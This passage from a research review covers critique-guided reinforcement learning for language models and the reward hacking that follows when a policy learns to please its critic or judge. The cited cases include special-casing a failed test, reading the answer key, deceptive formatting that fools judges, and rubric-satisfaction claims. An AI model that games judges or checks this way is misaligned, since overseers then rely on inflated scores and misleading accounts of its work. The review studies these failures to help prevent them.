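Zou and colleagues also looked for a way to predict, before training, which information would work. They tested how much the information improved the teacher's own success rate. This predicted the results well on the AppWorld benchmark, but on ALFWorld it correlated negatively with them for two of the three models. On ALFWorld, the teacher could copy the last action from a record without doing the earlier steps, so it succeeded without showing anything the policy could learn.

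A better measure was how much the information lowered the teacher's probability for the policy's words where the policy made a mistake, compared with the same point in other attempts at the task. This correlated positively with the gains in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, although the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.94. Useful information apparently has to change the teacher's probabilities where the policy went wrong, and both a good critique and a full solution can do that. This also matters for Critique-GRPO, because Zhang and colleagues compared critiques by how often they led to a correct revision, which is close to the less reliable measure.

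DemoPSD, another method in Robert and Qader's review, handles full solutions by ignoring the teacher wherever its probabilities differ too much from the policy's. They report that it beats both GRPO and SDPO. The rule should block copied answers, but like ICRL's weight, it could also suppress new steps the policy needs to learn.

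## When the model learns to please the critic

Correct weights and baselines don't protect against bad advice from the critic. The policy may learn to produce outputs that get favorable critiques instead of outputs that meet the task's requirements. How easily this happens depends on what sets the reward.

| Arrangement | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The critic advises and a verifier scores | RLTF-SD on puzzles and mathematics | The policy exploits gaps in the verifier |
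| The critic advises and also scores | Critique-Post-Edit | The policy exploits the critic's tastes and blind spots |
| Training rewards the critic when revisions succeed | ICRL | The critic supplies answers instead of explaining errors |

These arrangements can overlap. ICRL trains its critic, for example, but a verifier still scores the solver's attempts.

When a verifier sets the reward, the policy gains nothing just by pleasing the critic, because a revision that follows bad advice to a wrong answer gets a reward of 0. The policy can still exploit the verifier, and a critique may help it do so. If a critique of a program quotes the one test that failed, the policy can pass by adding a special case for that input. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a cruder exploit, in which self-improving agents read the answer key. Across six test suites, the runs that did this all scored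 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

### Essays that only the judge thought were better

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of what happens when the critic also does the scoring. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, served as both judge and author. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote it. This cycle ran five times for each of 23 human-written essays. Human annotators scored every version using the model's rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. No annotator saw two versions from the same series of rewrites.

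The GPT-3.5 judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. As the rewriting continued, the judge's scores rose well above the annotators' scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its rewrites, but the annotators' scores for its later rewrites went up.

When GPT-3.5 scored each essay in Pan and colleagues' experiment without the conversation that produced it, its scores stayed close to the human ones. This counts against their suspicion that judge and author share the same blind spots because they are the same model. If the essays had scored well because of a fixed weakness in the model, this separate judge should have overrated them too. The conversation seems to have mattered more than the shared weights.

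The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. When author and judge both saw one round, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, and they diverged further when both saw three. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was not statistically significant, though with 23 essays per setting, a real gap could have gone undetected. The result still suggests an easy precaution for training, which is to have the critic score each revision in a fresh prompt that contains neither the draft nor the critique.

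### The same divergence in training

No weights changed in the essay experiment. Later studies found the same divergence when they trained models on another model's scores, but they did not train on critique-guided revisions.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school maths problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. The model was then trained on these verdicts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes an accepted answer more likely relative to a rejected one. After two rounds, the model accepted 93.8% of its own answers, up from 71.6%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When training instead accepted or rejected answers by comparing them with the known answers, the model's verdicts did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the inflation came from the reward and not from DPO.

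Accuracy was this low because Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first, which left many wrong answers to exploit. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the fraction of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the fraction of right answers that it rejects. The judge then overstates accuracy by

$$(1-a)\,f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

Training can push $f$ towards 1, but the gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model was allowed to reason and was right 84% of the time, the gap after training was about 9 points. This limit may explain why Critique-GRPO still worked when Qwen3-8B's own verdicts set the reward. Qwen3-8B seldom failed its training questions, so it had few wrong answers to reward by mistake.

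Using more judges did not fix this. A panel from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. Telling the judge to recalculate the answer didn't help much, as it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before comparing the two cut that to 1.2%. This method requires that the judge can solve the problem and that a program can match the answers exactly, so it wouldn't work for essays.

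The damage can also appear late. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from an evaluator's answers to questions about each solution. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept climbing. Giving the evaluator the known answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

Open-ended tasks rarely have known answers, so a model often grades responses against a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training with weak graders produced large gains on medical and science questions, but these did not hold up when three stronger models checked the same criteria. Better grading reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the original model when they didn't. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects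 of quality declined as the total score rose. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the policy's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when the required derivation was missing.

Some results are more encouraging. *RLSR* (2025) reports that policies quickly learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, but mostly failed to fool GPT-4o. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent's accuracy in judging its own steps rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps. Those judgements had a small weight relative to the reward for completing the task, which limited what the agent could gain by distorting them.

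### Why critiques may speed it up

Unlike a score, a critique describes how to improve the judge's rating, and the policy applies that advice immediately. Suppose a judge overrates essays full of vivid adjectives, and the policy rarely writes that way. With scores alone, the policy has to produce those adjectives by chance before it can be rewarded for them. Once the critiques include advice to add vivid detail, the adjectives will appear in most revisions.

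Whether a policy learns to exploit a flawed judge depends a great deal on chance, according to *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026). In one run against a deliberately flawed judge, the policy produced a response that would have exploited the flaw only 5 times in 76,800 samples, and it never learned the exploit. In another run, the judge accepted any answer without the usual box around it, and the policy began to exploit this at step 150, after about 300 accepted examples. A critique that asked for the exploitable pattern could produce more than five examples in a single group of eight revisions. Critiques help with all-fail groups by making rare answers common, and this works just as well for bad answers that the judge rewards.

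The choice of baseline can add to the problem. RLTF-SD trains the policy to imitate revisions more strongly the further their average reward exceeds that of the drafts. If a judge gives drafts 6 and revisions 8, but a careful reader would give both 6, the policy learns to imitate revisions that are no better than the drafts.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a related exploit in a system that improves prompts without changing weights. The optimiser found which keywords the judge favoured, then rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate containing them. This raised the score but added nothing of substance.

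Critiques could also slow reward hacking if they point out the tricks the policy uses, as Critique-Post-Edit's critic does. None of these experiments compares training with and without revisions under the same flawed judge, so the size of either effect is unknown. Two papers use methods that would help with such a comparison. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge, which makes exploitation easier to isolate. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade the policy every 20 steps. If one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, a constant bias in either judge can't be the cause, because it would shift all of that judge's scores equally.

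### Rewarding the critic for successful revisions

One solution to bad critiques is to train the critic on their results. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a 770-million-parameter critic to help a fixed GPT-3 more than 200 times its size. They first trained the critic to imitate example critiques, then used PPO to reward it according to how closely GPT-3's revision matched a reference answer.

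GPT-3 initially alphabetized 63.7% of the word lists correctly. Critiques from the imitation stage lowered its accuracy to 38.9%, while critiques from the fully trained critic raised it to 66.1%. But the fixed instruction "Improve the answer." did almost as well, at 65.9%. Accurate critiques raised accuracy to 75.9%, so GPT-3 could have improved more with better critiques.

In ICRL, a critique earns a reward of 1 if the next attempt succeeds. Otherwise it earns the change in the task's score, which is zero unless the task gives partial credit. On ALFWorld, the critic's average reward rose from about 26% to about 60%. But the solver was improving at the same time and would have succeeded on some retries without a critique. Subtracting the success rate of unaided retries would show how much of the rise came from better critiques.

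Lin and colleagues also kept the trained solver fixed and changed only the critic. The table shows success rates in percent and average critique length in tokens.

| Critic | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld length | WebShop success | WebShop length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 90.5 | – | 76.0 | – |
| OSS-20B | 95.0 | 922 | 79.0 | 975 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.5 | 527 | 80.0 | 418 |
| ICRL's 8-billion-parameter critic | 95.0 | 57 | 78.5 | 94 |

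ICRL's critic wrote far shorter critiques than the larger critics and did about as well, but the comparison doesn't include a second attempt without a critique. If ALFWorld had 200 test tasks, the solver failed 19 at first and then completed eight or nine of them with each critic's help. It might have completed some of those by simply retrying.

*No More Stale Feedback* does include this control. In its method, ECHO, the policy attempts a task, the critic writes eight critiques of that attempt, and the policy tries again once with each critique. If the score rises from $s_0$ to $s_1$, the critic earns

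$$\ln \frac{1 - s_0 + 0.1}{1 - s_1 + 0.1}$$

An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05. The formula encourages the critic to keep finding faults in nearly perfect attempts. GRPO then updates both models, and the policy trains with the critique still in its prompt.

Late in training, critiques raised WebShop scores by 7.5 points over the first attempt, while new attempts without a critique raised them by 0.2. With Qwen3-4B, ECHO averaged 77.9 over four benchmarks, compared with 70.6 for GRPO. Freezing the critic instead of training it lowered ECHO's average to 69.5, which removed the whole gain over GRPO.

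*Critique-RL* (2025) found that critics rewarded only for the results of revisions failed to get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Depending on the reward, some became too cautious and encouraged the policy to keep its answer, while others pushed for changes that turned right answers into wrong ones. ICRL avoids this problem in training by sending the critic only failed attempts. But its critic then gets no practice at recognising correct attempts, which it would need to do where no verifier is available. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for sarcasm detection, adds a separate reward for giving correct answers high scores and wrong ones low scores.

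### Diagnosis or dictation

The critic gets the same reward for a successful revision whether it explained the error or supplied the answer. In the counting problem, suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time when told that it counted the multiples of 6 twice, and every time when told that the answer is 67. The second critique gets a higher average reward, so training favours it.

A critic that can't see the solution can only give the solver answers it can work out, but a failed attempt may contain much of what it needs. If ICRL's solver finds a potato in the fridge during a failed attempt, the critic can just pass on the location for the retry. The critic is prompted to give reusable tips, but its reward doesn't depend on whether they are reusable.

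Lin and colleagues print a critique about the apple in the sink that is partly a real diagnosis. Its advice to use the fridge for cooling applies to other tasks. But its warning against cooling an apple that is already cold is mistaken, because the solver never managed to cool the apple. The next attempt succeeded anyway, and the whole critique earned the full reward, including the mistaken tip.

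ECHO's results are similarly ambiguous. ECHO instructs its critic to give one or two high-level suggestions that avoid details of the attempt. But during training, the share of critiques that pointed to an exact error or decision rose from 13% to 42% on WebShop and from 10% to 47% on SciWorld, a simulation of science experiments. The share of WebShop revisions that fixed the problem named in the critique rose from 75% to 95%, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both trends would appear if the critic became better at diagnosing problems, but also if it gave more detailed orders and the policy learned to obey them. The critic also reads the official scoring result, and the paper warns that a flawed reward could train the critic to cater to the evaluator's quirks.

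*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) tested, on writing tasks, whether the content of a critique matters. Revising with a critique of the actual draft raised the score by 2.78 points, compared with 1.01 for a generic critique, 0.97 for no critique, and 0.55 for a critique of some other draft. Close to two thirds of the gain therefore depended on having the right critique, so a second attempt alone would not have done as well. But a critique that dictated the answer would also pass this test, because it too is specific to the problem.

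Reusing a critique on other answers to the same question doesn't settle the issue either. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* selected critiques that had corrected one answer, where any existed, and gave them to the policy along with its other answers to the same question. At least one of sixteen revised answers was then correct for 92.4% of GPQA Diamond questions, compared with 90.4% when each answer had its own critique. The paper suggests that good critiques contain guidance that also applies to other answers. But GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, so a critique that names the right option would have the same effect.

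A better test would keep the critique and change the problem. For example, the policy could be asked to count the numbers divisible by 2 or 3 up to 200 instead of 100. The warning about multiples of 6 would still help it reach the new answer, 133, but the original answer, 67, would not. If training the critic makes its critiques more effective on the original problems but not on altered ones, the critic is learning to give the policy answers.

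A critic may also learn cues that work on only one policy. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B gained 3.63 points from a critic tuned to it and 2.29 from one tuned to Llama 3.2 3B. This gap could be harmless, since different models need different advice. Akyürek and colleagues looked for a more worrying possibility, that critiques drift away from ordinary language, and saw little sign of it. Their only safeguard against such drift was a KL penalty during training.

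### Filtering critiques from a weak critic

Another approach leaves the critic unchanged and discards its bad critiques. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a small model criticises a larger one, and the algorithm keeps a critique only if it leads to a correct revision and passes a rubric for relevance and usefulness. The policy then learns from the remaining critiques through a loss like SDPO's.

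An example with invented numbers shows why both checks help. Suppose half of all critiques are useful and lead to a correct revision 60% of the time. The other half are useless, but the policy still revises correctly after 30% of them. Keeping only the critiques followed by correct revisions raises the useful share from 50% to 67%. If the rubric then accepts 90% of the remaining useful critiques and half of the useless ones, the share rises to 78%. The rubric alone would raise it to 64%.

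Before training, the benefit of critiques depended on the task. The policy was Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and the critic had 3.8 billion parameters. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, critiques raised the chance that at least one of sixteen answers was correct from 77.8% to 90.8%. The chance was still 88.0% when the critiques were replaced, where possible, with ones that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Most of the gain may therefore have come from the second attempt itself. On GPQA Diamond, these harmful critiques removed the entire gain.

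Training with the filter raised Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval from 61.6% to 68.7%, and the gain held to the end of training. On science questions, Qwen3-4B-Base with a smaller critic rose from 38.2% to 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the last epoch. No experiment removed either check, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

The method is meant to let weak supervisors guide stronger models on tasks the supervisors cannot judge. But checking whether a revision is correct requires something that can judge it. Without that check, the rubric is the only protection, and a plausible but useless critique can pass it.

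Kim and colleagues offer a partial substitute for an outcome check on tasks that lack one. Their judge reads the prompt, draft, critique and revision together. It rewards the critic if the critique names a real weakness, the policy acts on it, and that aspect of the answer improves. DPO then trains the policy to prefer its revisions to its drafts. On WritingBench, Qwen3-8B improved from 72.33 to 75.96, compared with 75.63 when the critic's reward depended only on whether the revision was better. Alternating between training the critic and the policy raised the score to 76.72.

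This moves the risk of reward hacking from the critic to the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same best candidate as the training judge for 89.5% of prompts. That agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Zhou found that judges from different companies can accept the same wrong answers. A blind comparison on 50 prompts is better evidence. Three human annotators preferred the model from alternating training to the one trained with a fixed critic by 36 to 5. The sample is small, but the policy evidently learned more than how to satisfy the judge.

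### Correct answers with borrowed reasoning

The evidence largely supports the claim that a verifier blocks most of this problem when models train on revisions in mathematics or programming. Known answers kept scores accurate in Zhou's experiment, and they prevented a collapse in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* even when only 1% of prompts had them.

Verifying only the final answer doesn't show whether the policy could have reached it unaided. The RLTF revision that solved the islanders' puzzle without testing any cases still received the full reward. Hong and colleagues rewrite the reasoning so that it no longer mentions the critique, but this doesn't solve the problem because the conclusions can still depend on the critique.

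Borrowed reasoning is harmful when the original prompt doesn't contain enough information to justify it. The counting problem justifies subtracting the 16, which is the kind of step the method is meant to teach. But a request to find a potato in an unfamiliar kitchen doesn't say where the potato is, and a policy trained on revisions that went straight to the fridge may look there first in every kitchen. Testing it in new kitchens with the potato somewhere else would reveal the mistake, but the policy would look skilled if tested only on the training tasks.
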